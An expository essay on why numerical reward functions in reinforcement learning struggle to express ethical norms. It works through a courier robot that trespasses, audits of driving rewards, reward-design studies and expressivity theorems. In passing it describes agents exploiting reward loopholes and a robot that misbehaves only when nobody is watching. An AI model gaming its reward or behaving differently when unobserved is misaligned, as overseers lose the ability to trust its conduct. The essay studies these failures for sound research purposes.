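# Numerical reward functions in reinforcement learning and their limits for expressing ethical norms

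## What a reward function is and what a norm asks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it learns to favour the actions that lead to the largest total reward. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. A designer who wants a robot to walk, or a program to win at chess, specifies that goal by writing the reward function.

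Many designers now use reward functions to state ethical and social aims too. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, reconstruct the reasoning behind this trend: moral good and evil are further goals that a user can specify, so they can go into a separate reward function or into the one that already describes the task. In practice, designers usually attach punishments to unsafe or unethical choices. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, remarks that researchers have said little in general terms about how to choose those punishments or where to apply them.

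Knoks and Slavkovik call the reasoning sensible, and it appears to be. Whether it works depends on what a learning agent can learn from a sum of numbers, and on what a norm (a standard that requires, forbids or permits behaviour) demands of those it applies to.

### The agent's loop

The usual account is in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. At each time step t, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state Sₜ, and picks an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and a new state Sₜ₊₁, and the process repeats. A run is the sequence S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂ and so on. The environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will, including a robot's own motors. The reward computation is also outside the agent, because it defines the task.

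A Markov decision process, or MDP, is this loop with one restriction. For every state s and action a, there is a fixed probability p(s′, r | s, a) of moving to state s′ with reward r, and that probability depends on nothing earlier than s and a. Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include every fact about the past that affects the future. A robot's state must include its battery charge if that affects what happens next, and, if the robot has obligations, whether it has broken one. A reward that depends only on the current state, action and next state is a Markov reward.

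The agent's policy, π, is its rule for acting: for each state it gives the probability of each action. Comparing policies takes a total, the return. In tasks that end, such as a game or a trip through a maze, the simplest return is the plain sum of the rewards. Tasks without an end need a correction, since an agent that earned +1 on every step would run up an infinite return. The usual correction is discounting, which multiplies each later reward by a further factor γ between 0 and 1. The expected return of a policy is then

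V(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

where E averages over the runs that π produces, with all the luck in them. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9 the tenth reward counts for about 39% of its face value, and a constant +1 for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. At γ = 1 the formula gives back the plain sum.

An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected return from every starting state. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) note in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.

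Everything the designer wants enters this calculation through the rewards, R. States and actions can be long lists of sensor readings and motor settings, but rewards, in the textbook's phrase, "are always single numbers". In one of its examples, a robot collects empty cans in an office. Each can earns a reward of 1, and a flat battery, after which somebody has to rescue the robot, brings a reward of −3. Delays aside, the optimal policy trades one rescue against three cans, whether or not anyone believes they are equivalent.

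### The reward hypothesis

Sutton turned this way of stating tasks into a general claim in 2004. His reward hypothesis proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...". The signal is the reward, and scalar means that it is a single number, not a list. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit the hypothesis to both Sutton and Michael Littman.

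"All" means the claim has no exceptions, but "well thought of" doesn't specify what would count as a failure, so anyone who wants to test the claim has to define that phrase first. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, for instance, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) take it to mean that the reward ranks policies exactly as the goal does, and then work out which goals allow this.

A single number became the default because it lets the learning algorithm stay the same whatever the goal is. A maze robot gets −1 for every step before it escapes, a chess program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the same family of methods can train both. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also point to the well-understood and efficient algorithms that researchers inherit when they build on Markov models. Someone who states a goal in another form has to show that comparable tools exist for it.

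John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues point out that if one accepts both this definition and Sutton's hypothesis, succeeding at reinforcement learning would be enough to succeed at building AI. In 2021 David Silver and colleagues proposed a related thesis, "reward is enough", which holds that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward.

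By 2024, researchers often presupposed the hypothesis, according to Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan. They compare its role in the field to that of the Church–Turing thesis in the theory of computation, the claim that a simple abstract machine can compute exactly what step-by-step procedures can. Abel and Herrmann (2025) still made it a main topic of their lecture on reward in *Reinforcement Learning*, a course at the University of Edinburgh.

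In *Reinforcement Learning*, a set of slides for their textbook, Sutton and Barto ask whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal and answer, "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". In the textbook, they also warn that a reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces but lose the game.

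That advice is hard to apply to norms, because many norms govern how a goal is pursued. A rule against cheating, for example, restricts how a player may win without changing the aim of winning. Still, Sutton and Barto suggest some rewards that depend on how a robot acts, such as a small penalty for jerky movements of a robot arm and a negative reward for the can-collecting robot when it bumps into things "or when somebody yells at it". The penalty for being yelled at is already a crude numerical version of a social norm. It depends on the yelling rather than the behavior that provoked it, so a robot that misbehaves only when nobody is around avoids this penalty.

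### Six things norms do

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) sorts norms by source into legal norms such as traffic law, social norms such as queuing, and ethical norms such as fairness in automated decisions. For someone writing a reward function, what a norm does matters more than where it comes from. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties, has operators for obligation (O), permission (P) and prohibition (F). Ordinary norms use all three, attach deadlines to them, and combine them.

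The simplest norms prohibit an act, such as smoking in a hospital corridor. One look at the corridor is enough to tell whether anyone is breaking the rule.

Other norms require something by a deadline, such as returning a library book by Friday. A borrower who still has the book on Tuesday has done nothing wrong. To judge the case on Friday evening, one must know the date and whether the borrower returned the book that week, and neither fact is visible in what the borrower is doing at that moment.

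Norms can also permit an action without requiring it. A passenger may take any free seat on a train, or stand. Permission fits awkwardly into a theory of maximisation, where any difference in return favours one option over another. Paying the passenger a small bonus for sitting down would encourage sitting, which is different from allowing it.

Some duties arise only after a breach. A driver must not scrape parked cars, and a driver who has scraped one must leave a note with a name and number. Logicians call the second duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. Leaving the note does not undo the first wrong, and it is better never to scrape a car and so never need to leave a note. If a designer simply rewarded leaving notes, a large enough reward would make scraping cars part of the optimal policy.

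Norms also have exceptions. Drivers must stop at a red light, but an ambulance on an emergency call may drive through. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* represents this as an obligation to stop, O p, and a conditional permission not to stop in an emergency, P(¬p | q). Taken literally, the two clash whenever q holds, and the paper uses them as its example of a normative conflict. People rarely notice a conflict because they read the second rule as an exception to the first.

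Finally, some norms take priority over others. Knoks and Slavkovik use a stock example from moral philosophy in which you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and, on the way, could save a drowning child. You must save the child even if that means breaking the promise, but the promise still explains why you owe your friend an apology. Some priorities are a matter of weight, so enough of the lesser consideration can outweigh the greater one. Others are strict, as in this example, where keeping any number of dinner promises would not justify letting the child drown.

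Knoks and Slavkovik point out that "good" and "bad" come in degrees, while "required" and "forbidden" do not. Rewards also come in degrees, but they may still produce dutiful behaviour, since a reward can be highest for exactly the action that duty requires. Someone has to set the numbers so that this happens. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the design of a reward that balances obligations and permissions as "full of pitfalls", and therefore keeps the agent's mission separate from its normative constraints.

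Appropriateness is a broader notion than any one of the six. An action is appropriate if it fits its situation, the role of the person who does it, and the community, as judged by the norms that hold there. A doctor may ask a patient to undress. The same words from the receptionist, ten metres away, would be grounds for a complaint. (Philosophers have fuller theories; Knoks and Slavkovik put "appropriate" in a family with "fitting" and "justified", separate from both duty and goodness.)

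### The courier and the garden

Suppose a courier robot has to deliver a parcel to a door. It earns +10 on delivery and −1 for every step, without discounting. Cutting through a private garden takes 2 steps, for a return of 10 − 2 = 8, while the road takes 6 steps, for a return of 10 − 6 = 4. A norm forbids crossing the garden, but the reward function has no term for the garden.

The optimal policy is to trespass, so a robot that does so has not malfunctioned. A better learning algorithm would only find the garden route sooner. The penalty of −1 per step is a reasonable way to discourage dawdling, but it also favors trespassing, because the robot gains one point for each of the four steps it saves. Discounting would not help, since at γ = 0.9 the garden route returns 7.1 and the road about 1.2.

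Abel, Precup and colleagues frame reward design as a thought experiment about Alice, a designer, and Bob, a learning agent. In the garden case, Alice may know whose lawn it is, but Bob learns from the reward alone and cannot find out. The owner is a third person, and her claim affects what Bob learns only if Alice writes it into the reward.

All six functions of norms have a version in the courier's world, and they differ in what a reward has to draw on.

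| What the norm does | In the courier's world | What the reward has to draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids | Do not enter the garden | The current step |
| Requires by a deadline | Deliver the medicine within 8 steps | A count of steps |
| Permits | Walk on either pavement of the road | Nothing, so long as neither side carries a penalty |
| Imposes a duty after a breach | After crossing the garden, ring the owner's bell | A record of the crossing |
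| Allows an exception | Cross the garden if fire blocks the road | The state of the road |
| Takes priority | Help an injured pedestrian before delivering | A loss that no delivery, or no number of deliveries, outweighs |

### Inexpressible and misspecified norms

A large enough penalty for entering the garden would prevent the trespass in the original example. With a penalty of p, the garden returns 8 − p, which is less than the road's 4 whenever p is larger than 4. If p = 5, for example, the garden returns 3 and the robot takes the road. A reward of the ordinary form can therefore make the best policy obey the norm, but Alice did not write one. Such a norm is misspecified, meaning that the given form of reward could have expressed it, but the designer left it out or wrote it wrongly.

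Mistakes other than leaving the norm out could produce the same result. Alice could have remembered the garden but set the penalty at 3, in which case the garden route would return 5 and still have the highest return. Or she could have penalised the wrong event, such as the owner's shouting.

An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has the same structure but involves no ethics. A designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, without discounting, and finds that the robot never gets better at escaping. Every policy that eventually escapes earns exactly 1, so a slow escape counts as much as a quick one. A reward of −1 per step would have favored quick escapes, which the designer wanted but had not specified.

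A norm is inexpressible in a given form of reward function when no choice of numbers makes the right behaviour the best policy. For example, suppose a robot must ring the owner's bell after delivering a parcel if it crossed the garden, but must not disturb the owner if it came by the road. If the state records only where the robot is and whether it still has the parcel, the state on the doorstep is the same after either route, so a Markov reward must assign the same number to ringing in both cases. Any number that makes ringing the best action after crossing the garden also makes it the best action after coming by the road.

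The reward can treat the two arrivals differently if the designer adds one yes-or-no entry to the state, "has crossed the garden". A claim that some norm is inexpressible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the form of reward and the contents of the state. Some such limits disappear when the designer adds a little memory. Others may remain, and identifying them requires mathematical analysis beyond the courier example.

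A robot may violate a norm because its reward function misspecifies the norm or because the reward function cannot express it. The misbehaviour can look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Designers can fix a misspecified norm by choosing better numbers, whereas an inexpressible one requires a richer state, several rewards instead of one, or a constraint outside the reward. Misbehaviour alone is therefore weak evidence against scalar rewards, since the designers may have just chosen the wrong numbers.

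The owner may be waving the robot through or shooing it away, and perhaps nobody can write a rule that tells the two gestures apart from camera images. If the images do contain enough information to distinguish them, then some reward function over the images would express the norm. The case still counts as misspecification, though it would be harsh to call it a slip by the designer.

### Kinds of evidence

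Several kinds of evidence bear on these failures, and each supports different conclusions. Surveys of the literature can establish how often researchers put norms into a reward as plain numbers, though not whether the resulting agents behave well. A theorem can prove that no reward of a stated form picks out a certain behaviour, which no number of failed experiments could do, but it holds only under its assumptions about states, policies and preferences. The mathematical work assumes that a norm requires only that the best policy obey it, and philosophical argument can examine that assumption. In small simulated worlds, researchers can often compute the optimal policy exactly and so tell a bad reward from a bad learner, but these settings are only about as rich as the courier's. Experiments with language models come closer to the norms people live by, but the reward often comes from a trained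 network, so a failure can have several causes at once. Failures in deployed systems show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, though outsiders seldom know the reward function well enough to tell which of the two failures occurred.

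## What surveys show about how researchers write rewards

Machine ethics studies how to make autonomous systems behave ethically. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) come closest to a complete survey of the field's work with reinforcement learning. They searched seven databases for papers containing "reinforcement learning" and at least one of eight other phrases, such as "machine ethics", "robot ethics" and "value alignment". From the 605 results, they kept the journal articles, conference papers and book chapters that were published before 4 January 2024 and were about both subjects.

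It is unclear how many papers Vishwanath and colleagues included in their review. They give 62 in the introduction and 48 where they describe the selection, but their tables list 35 different papers by the part of the learning system that the researchers changed and 42 by the type of reinforcement learning they used. Any percentage drawn from the review is therefore rough, but the papers in each table are easy to count.

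| What the researchers changed | Papers |
|---|---|
| Reward function | 22 |
| Policy | 8 |
| Value function (the agent's estimates of future return) | 3 |
| Objective function of the neural network | 2 |
| Something else, such as the set of available actions | 4 |

Four papers appear in two rows, so 22 of 35 papers (63%) put ethics into the reward function. Many of the papers that change the policy also use numerical rewards, typically through inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent watches an expert and infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour.

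But not all 22 papers use a single number. Ten of them also appear in the review's list of multi-objective methods, which give the agent one reward for its task and another for its ethics. Some of these methods combine the two rewards in a weighted sum, while others keep them separate for longer. The review's tables do not show which papers do which.

Only three papers use constrained or safe reinforcement learning, in which the designer limits what the agent may do while it pursues its reward. One is purely theoretical. This count probably understates how much relevant work exists, because the search phrases all concern ethics or value alignment. The search would miss a paper about keeping a robot out of dangerous areas unless the paper contained one of those phrases.

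### Unstated ethics

Most of the papers never state their ethical specification, and most don't say who decided what counts as right. Vishwanath and colleagues therefore had to assign many of the ethical theories themselves. If researchers had encoded social norms, the paper counted as deontological, that is, based on duty, even if the agent then maximised a utility function. If a paper mentioned no rules or norms, it counted as consequentialist. This produced 12 deontological papers and 11 consequentialist ones, along with 13 based on the values of human experts and 4 on virtue ethics. (A few papers have two labels.)

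By this rule, a courier robot with a penalty for entering the garden would be labeled deontological, even though it still weighs the penalty against the steps it would save by crossing. The labels are much more informative about where the numbers came from than about how the agent decides.

Teams also rarely used the same test problems, and they generally compared their agents with agents that had no representation of ethics at all. It is worth checking that an agent with an ethical reward beats one without, as it should, but this comparison cannot show whether a constraint or a logical rule would have worked better. Many of the test problems involved sharing resources fairly or avoiding forbidden squares on a grid, and others included a vegan version of Pac-Man and a game about litter. Vishwanath and colleagues found it hard to see some of the problems as specifically ethical, such as one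 in which a robot chef learns which meals its owner likes.

### Logic and scores in the wider field

The preference for rewards is less visible in machine ethics as a whole. In their survey of the field, *Computational Machine Ethics*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) include a table of decision methods with 25 entries that use logic and 6 that use reinforcement learning. They chose works to represent the range of approaches, without trying to be exhaustive, and concentrated on single agents, so the ratio does not estimate how many papers of each kind exist. The table does show that machine ethicists have an established alternative to rewards, in which a designer writes the obligations in a formal language and a program works out which actions they permit.

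People can trace how a logic-based program reached its decision, but someone has to encode every relevant fact by hand, and Zhong and colleagues find few complete implementations in real situations. Methods that score actions with numbers tend to produce a working prototype more easily. This is a good practical reason to use numbers, but it provides little evidence about whether they capture the norm.

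In one of the survey's examples, a household robot built by Van Dang and colleagues in 2017 scores each possible action from −5 to 5 on each of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The robot adds the three scores and performs the action with the highest total. Asimov's laws have a strict order, in which a robot must obey people unless obeying would harm someone, but adding the scores does not preserve that order. If a diabetic asks for a very sweet dessert, serving it might score −3 for safety and +5 for obedience, a total of 2, while refusing might score +3 and −5, a total of −2. If both actions score the same on the third law, the robot serves the dessert. More cautious scores would fix this case, but the designers would have to anticipate it.

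### Cake or Death

One of the six reinforcement-learning entries, *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016), is an early argument for the approach. Vishwanath and colleagues, whose search had gaps, do not list it. Abel and colleagues object that rule-based systems need all their ethical rules in advance. They wanted an agent that could learn what is ethical while already making decisions, and they illustrated the idea with Cake or Death, a toy problem from Stuart Armstrong.

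In this problem an agent can bake a cake or kill, and it does not know which of the two is ethical. The designers treat the correct ethics as a hidden part of the state. In the state "cake", baking is right, and in the state "death", killing is right. The reward function is:

- 1 for baking a cake when the state is "cake"
- 3 for killing when the state is "death"
- 0 otherwise

The agent cannot observe the state directly, so the task is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent acts on its beliefs about the state. Let q be the probability it assigns to "death". If it acts only once, killing has an expected reward of 3q and baking has 1 − q, so killing has the higher expected reward whenever q is above 1/4. At even odds, the expected reward is 1.5 for killing and 0.5 for baking.

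The agent does better if it can find out the answer first. With even odds and a reliable answer, its expected reward is ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, so it should ask as long as asking lowers its reward by less than 0.5. Abel and colleagues like this formulation mainly because an optimal agent values information about ethics, which improves its later decisions, and cannot make its objective easier by staying ignorant. They note that some agents in Armstrong's earlier formulation could benefit from avoiding such information.

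The weak point is the "otherwise" case, which gives 0 for killing when killing is wrong, the same as for doing nothing. If the designers had put −100 there instead, killing would be worth 3q − 100(1 − q), and it would beat baking only when q was above 101/104, or about 97%. This is a toy example meant to demonstrate a way of learning, so it would be unfair to hold the original numbers against it. Still, its ethics depend heavily on an entry that most readers would skip, and a reward of the same form could have used a much better value.

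### Rewards for automated driving

Driving is a better test of how researchers write rewards, because the tasks are realistic and people broadly agree on what bad driving is. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed the reward functions in 19 papers, including every paper on reinforcement learning for automated driving that they could find at a top robotics or machine-learning venue. They examined ten closely, usually writing to the researchers for the missing details, because only one of the ten fully described its reward, discounting, time steps and stopping conditions.

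The audit consists of eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four means that the reward function has a flaw:

1. It rewards behaviour that the designer thinks will help, as well as the outcomes the designer wants.
2. It ranks two drives in the opposite order from the one people agree on.
3. It tolerates more risk than people do.
4. It has a loophole that an agent can learn to exploit.

The other four are warning signs. A reward function may omit something that matters, count the same outcome twice, be designed by trial and error, or be described incompletely. The courier's original reward left out the garden, so it fails the check for omissions.

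The first flaw is reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards for helpful behaviour. Knox and colleagues confidently identified it in 13 of the 19 papers. Some designers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, and others penalised changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes may speed up learning, but it also discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Some shaping methods are mathematically guaranteed not to change which policies are optimal, but none of the eight closely studied papers with shaping mentioned such a guarantee.

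For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and in seven of the nine the crash had the higher return. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards hardly apply.) Four of the nine show how this happens:

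| Driving task | Stay parked | Crash halfway | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Highway with overtaking | 0 | 673.9 | 1,357.9 |
| Intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA reward gives one point for each metre of progress. In the estimate, the car earns 500 points for progress before the crash and 3 for its speed, then loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the damage. These returns depend on assumptions about route lengths and speeds, but no reasonable change to those assumptions would make such a small damage penalty significant. The estimates also leave out discounting, which most of the papers used in training. Discounting would make a later crash count for even less.

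The intersection reward, which Isele and colleagues published in 2018, puts the drives in the right order. For rewards like this, Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. The reward function gives −0.01 for every time step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. They assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car waits until the time limit of 20 seconds. The returns are then:

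- safe crossing: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- staying parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1

If p is the probability of crossing safely, driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. That is p/(1 − p) ≈ 5.06 safe crossings for every crash. Adding the half crossing before the crash itself makes about 5.56 crossings per collision. The route is six lanes wide, or about 0.02 km, so this reward function favours driving over staying parked as long as the car travels more than 0.11 km per collision.

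By this measure, none of the nine reward functions requires a car to drive as safely as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Even the strictest would favour driving with 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as Knox and colleagues roughly estimate for such a teenager.

These errors are in the numbers and could be corrected without changing the form of the reward. Under the same assumptions, with a collision penalty of 90,000 instead of 10, the intersection reward would require 1,000 km between crashes. The researchers may have had reason to avoid penalties that large, because an agent crashes often when it starts learning and may learn never to move if each crash loses it 90,000 points. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting with a competent policy or raising the penalty gradually as the agent improves. They argue that, in either case, the final reward should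 reflect the risk people would accept.

Traffic law raises a similar problem. One of the ten reward functions deducts 10 points when a run ends because the car ran a red light, and 50 when it ends because the car ran out of time. A car that is about to run out of time therefore loses less by running the light. Knox and colleagues also considered using legal penalties to measure obedience, but these come as fines, hours in court and sometimes prison, with no obvious rate for converting between them. Even with such a rate, the penalty may not account for the harm an offence does to other people.

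### Rewards by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had started with a weighted sum and adjusted it by hand until the agent drove acceptably. Trial and error is also used outside driving. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way.

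Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, to design a reward for a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner of the grid and water is in another. The agent is hungry on any step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then has to return to the water. The goal is for the agent to be hungry on as few of the 200 steps as possible.

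Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and could train agents and revise their choices for about an hour. They received $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best results. A simple correct answer is to give 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it.

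Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a reward function whose optimal policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most failures occurred when the food and water were in opposite corners; when they were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submissions worked. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best (1), being both was worst (−1), and being hungry but not thirsty was fairly good (0.3). The optimal policy for that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever. Each step there earns about 0.3, whereas a trip to distant food allows only a few meals before the agent gets thirsty and has to walk back at −1 per step.

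According to Booth and colleagues, the main cause was that participants scored each situation by how good it seemed and forgot that the agent would add up the scores. About 83% of them reasoned this way at some point, and only 30% mentioned accumulation. This matters for norms because a designer is likely to ask questions like "how bad is it to be in the garden?" The designer can't use the answer to set a reward without also working out how many points the agent could earn by going there.

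Participants also tended to fit the reward to one algorithm. Among the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked them by how well the agents did at the real task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean an identical order.

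The same thing could easily happen with a penalty for breaking a norm. In the courier's world, we can calculate that any penalty above 4 makes the road the better route. In larger tasks nobody can calculate this threshold, so designers may raise the penalty until the agent they are training follows the norm. In the courier's world, a poor learner might stay out of the garden at a penalty of 3 only because it never discovered the shortcut, but a better learner with the same reward would find it and trespass.

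Hungry Thirsty is one small task, and most of the participants were students. But Booth and colleagues knew the true goal and could check each submission against it. Designers of ethical rewards usually can't do this. When they want a robot to behave considerately, they seldom have an independent score they can use to detect that the reward function is wrong.

### Why one number remains the default

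Common software makes a single number the easiest choice. In Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library, each environment's step function takes an action and returns a new observation, a single-number reward, two flags for whether the run has ended, and a dictionary of extra information. A designer can record trespasses in the dictionary, but standard learning algorithms do not learn from it, so the trespasses have no effect on behaviour until someone subtracts a penalty for them from the reward. Extensions such as Safety-Gymnasium, which returns a separate cost, and MO-Gymnasium, which returns a list of rewards, let designers keep these quantities separate, but they require algorithms designed to use the additional numbers.

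The 22 papers in the review are weak evidence that rewards are an adequate way to express norms. The researchers may have compared the alternatives and decided that a reward was best, or they may have used a reward because their software library was designed for one, and the count of papers would be the same either way. The driving audit and the Booth study are weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, since they show that people often write bad rewards for goals that a good reward could have expressed.

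Automation changes who writes the reward function more than it changes the function's form. Booth and colleagues discuss AutoRL, a family of methods that automatically search for a good reward function. These methods usually fix the reward before choosing the other settings, which is risky if the best reward depends on those settings. Language models can now write reward code too. A typical system gives the model a description of the task, trains an agent with the code it produces, and asks it to revise the code based on the results. Code that works with a standard training program still has to return one number per step.

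A language model may well avoid some of the arithmetic mistakes Booth's participants made, and it can try far more reward functions in an hour. But it still needs a measure of success to choose between them. If that measure counts parcels delivered but not gardens crossed, a longer search will only find better ways to reward cutting through gardens.

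## Theorems on which behaviour a single reward can pick out

A search for a reward function can succeed only if a suitable function exists. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues investigated when one does. They split the designer's job into two steps, choosing a task and then expressing it to the learning agent as a reward. The rewards in the driving papers were misspecified in the second step, whereas the theorems concern tasks that no Markov reward can express.

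### Three ways to state a task

What a reward can express depends on what counts as a task, and Abel and colleagues considered three definitions:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Alice lists the policies she would accept. The reward must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice ranks policies, or some of them, and their expected returns must follow her ranking.
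- **An ordering of trajectories.** A trajectory is the full record of one run, with every state and action up to a fixed length. Alice ranks these records, and their returns must follow her ranking.

A norm that only separates right conduct from wrong fits the first definition. If Alice also thinks that trespassing and admitting it is better than trespassing and saying nothing, she needs one of the other two definitions.

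For each definition, there is at least one world and one task that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the robot may choose any of the four directions but must then keep to it. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, a fixed discount factor and deterministic policies, and it does not address how hard the reward would be to learn from.

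### Two corridors

A smaller example shows why. A hospital robot passes through two corridors on every run, whatever it does. It must keep left in both corridors or right in both, so that people can predict where it will be. Its state records which corridor it is in, but not which side it used in the first corridor.

A Markov reward for this task comes down to four numbers. Let l₁ and r₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and l₂ and r₂ the rewards in the second, with any discounting already included. The four possible policies then have these returns:

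- left, left: l₁ + l₂
- right, right: r₁ + r₂
- left, right: l₁ + r₂
- right, left: r₁ + l₂

The returns of the two consistent policies add up to l₁ + l₂ + r₁ + r₂, and so do the returns of the two mixed policies. If both consistent policies are optimal, with return V, then the returns of the mixed policies must also add up to 2V. Neither can be more than V, since V is the highest possible return, so both are exactly V, and a robot that switches sides halfway gets the same return as one that follows the norm.

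Alice could relax her requirement and let the acceptable policies have different returns, as long as each of them beats every unacceptable one. This still fails for her norm, because the consistent policies would then have a larger total return than the inconsistent ones, and the two totals are equal. Abel and colleagues show that a reward can meet this weaker standard for some other tasks that fail the stricter one. For example, suppose the robot may sound its siren in one of the corridors but not in both. If it earns 1 for each corridor it passes quietly, the three acceptable policies return 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one returns 0. However, this reward gives the highest return to never using the siren, which the norm does not ask for.

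If Alice only needs the best policy to obey the norm, the corridor proof is no obstacle. She can reward keeping left in both corridors, and the robot will comply. But she can't leave the choice of side open while forbidding the robot to switch sides. The task is inexpressible because it combines a permission with a requirement of consistency.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general condition in an appendix to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A set of policies is exactly the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if Alice can specify it by listing the permitted actions in each state and accepting every policy that keeps to the lists. The reward is then 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other.

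Many norms have this form, including a ban on entering the garden and permission to walk on either pavement. A deadline also has this form if the state includes a clock. The corridor norm does not, because what the robot may do in the second corridor depends on what it did in the first.

The same construction can make any single deterministic policy the only optimal one. This is a strong result in favour of rewards, but it has limited practical use. Alice would have to know the right action in every state before she could write the reward, and with that knowledge she could program the robot directly.

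Norms that require randomness are another exception. Skalse and Abate give the example of rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward makes it uniquely optimal to play all three with equal probability. The same problem arises if two patients have an equal claim to the last wheelchair and the fair thing is to toss a coin. If the robot gets the same reward for giving it to either patient, then always giving it to the first patient is also optimal. If the rewards differ, the optimal policy always gives it to the same patient. Alice can avoid the problem if tossing a coin is one of the robot's actions, because she can then reward the toss itself.

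### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues provide a method for small worlds that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, each multiplied by the average number of times the policy takes that action there, with later occasions discounted. Requiring one policy to have a higher expected return than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of such inequalities, can then find rewards that satisfy them all or show that there are none.

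For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Find the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. Require all the acceptable policies to have the same return.
3. Require them to beat every policy on the fringe by at least a margin ε.
4. Choose the rewards that make ε as large as possible.

If ε is above zero, those rewards express the task; otherwise, no reward does. Checking the fringe is enough, because any series of improvements that turns an unacceptable policy into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time must pass through the fringe. Such a series exists for every unacceptable policy.

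In the corridor case, the fringe consists of the two mixed policies. The third step requires l₁ + r₂ + ε ≤ V and r₁ + l₂ + ε ≤ V. Adding the two inequalities gives 2V + 2ε ≤ 2V, so ε cannot be positive, and the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input if the rewards can be any real numbers. If Alice has to choose them from a finite list, a version of the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve it in general. Even with real-valued rewards, the input can be enormous because it includes the list of acceptable policies. A courier that can make four moves on each of 100 squares has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, deterministic policies, and a norm like "keep out of the garden" accepts a great many of them.

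Abel and colleagues also used the algorithm to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the policies in a set became more different from one another. The corridor is therefore not an isolated case. But these results are little help in estimating what proportion of norms are inexpressible, because random sets of policies are very unlike norms, which are usually short rules, many of which are lists of permitted actions.

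In another experiment, a robot crosses a small grid with a goal and a fire, and it slips sideways 35% of the time. Only two policies, both very cautious, counted as acceptable. A standard learner quickly found one of them when trained with the reward that the algorithm computed. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour, so the usual reward misspecified a task that another reward could express.

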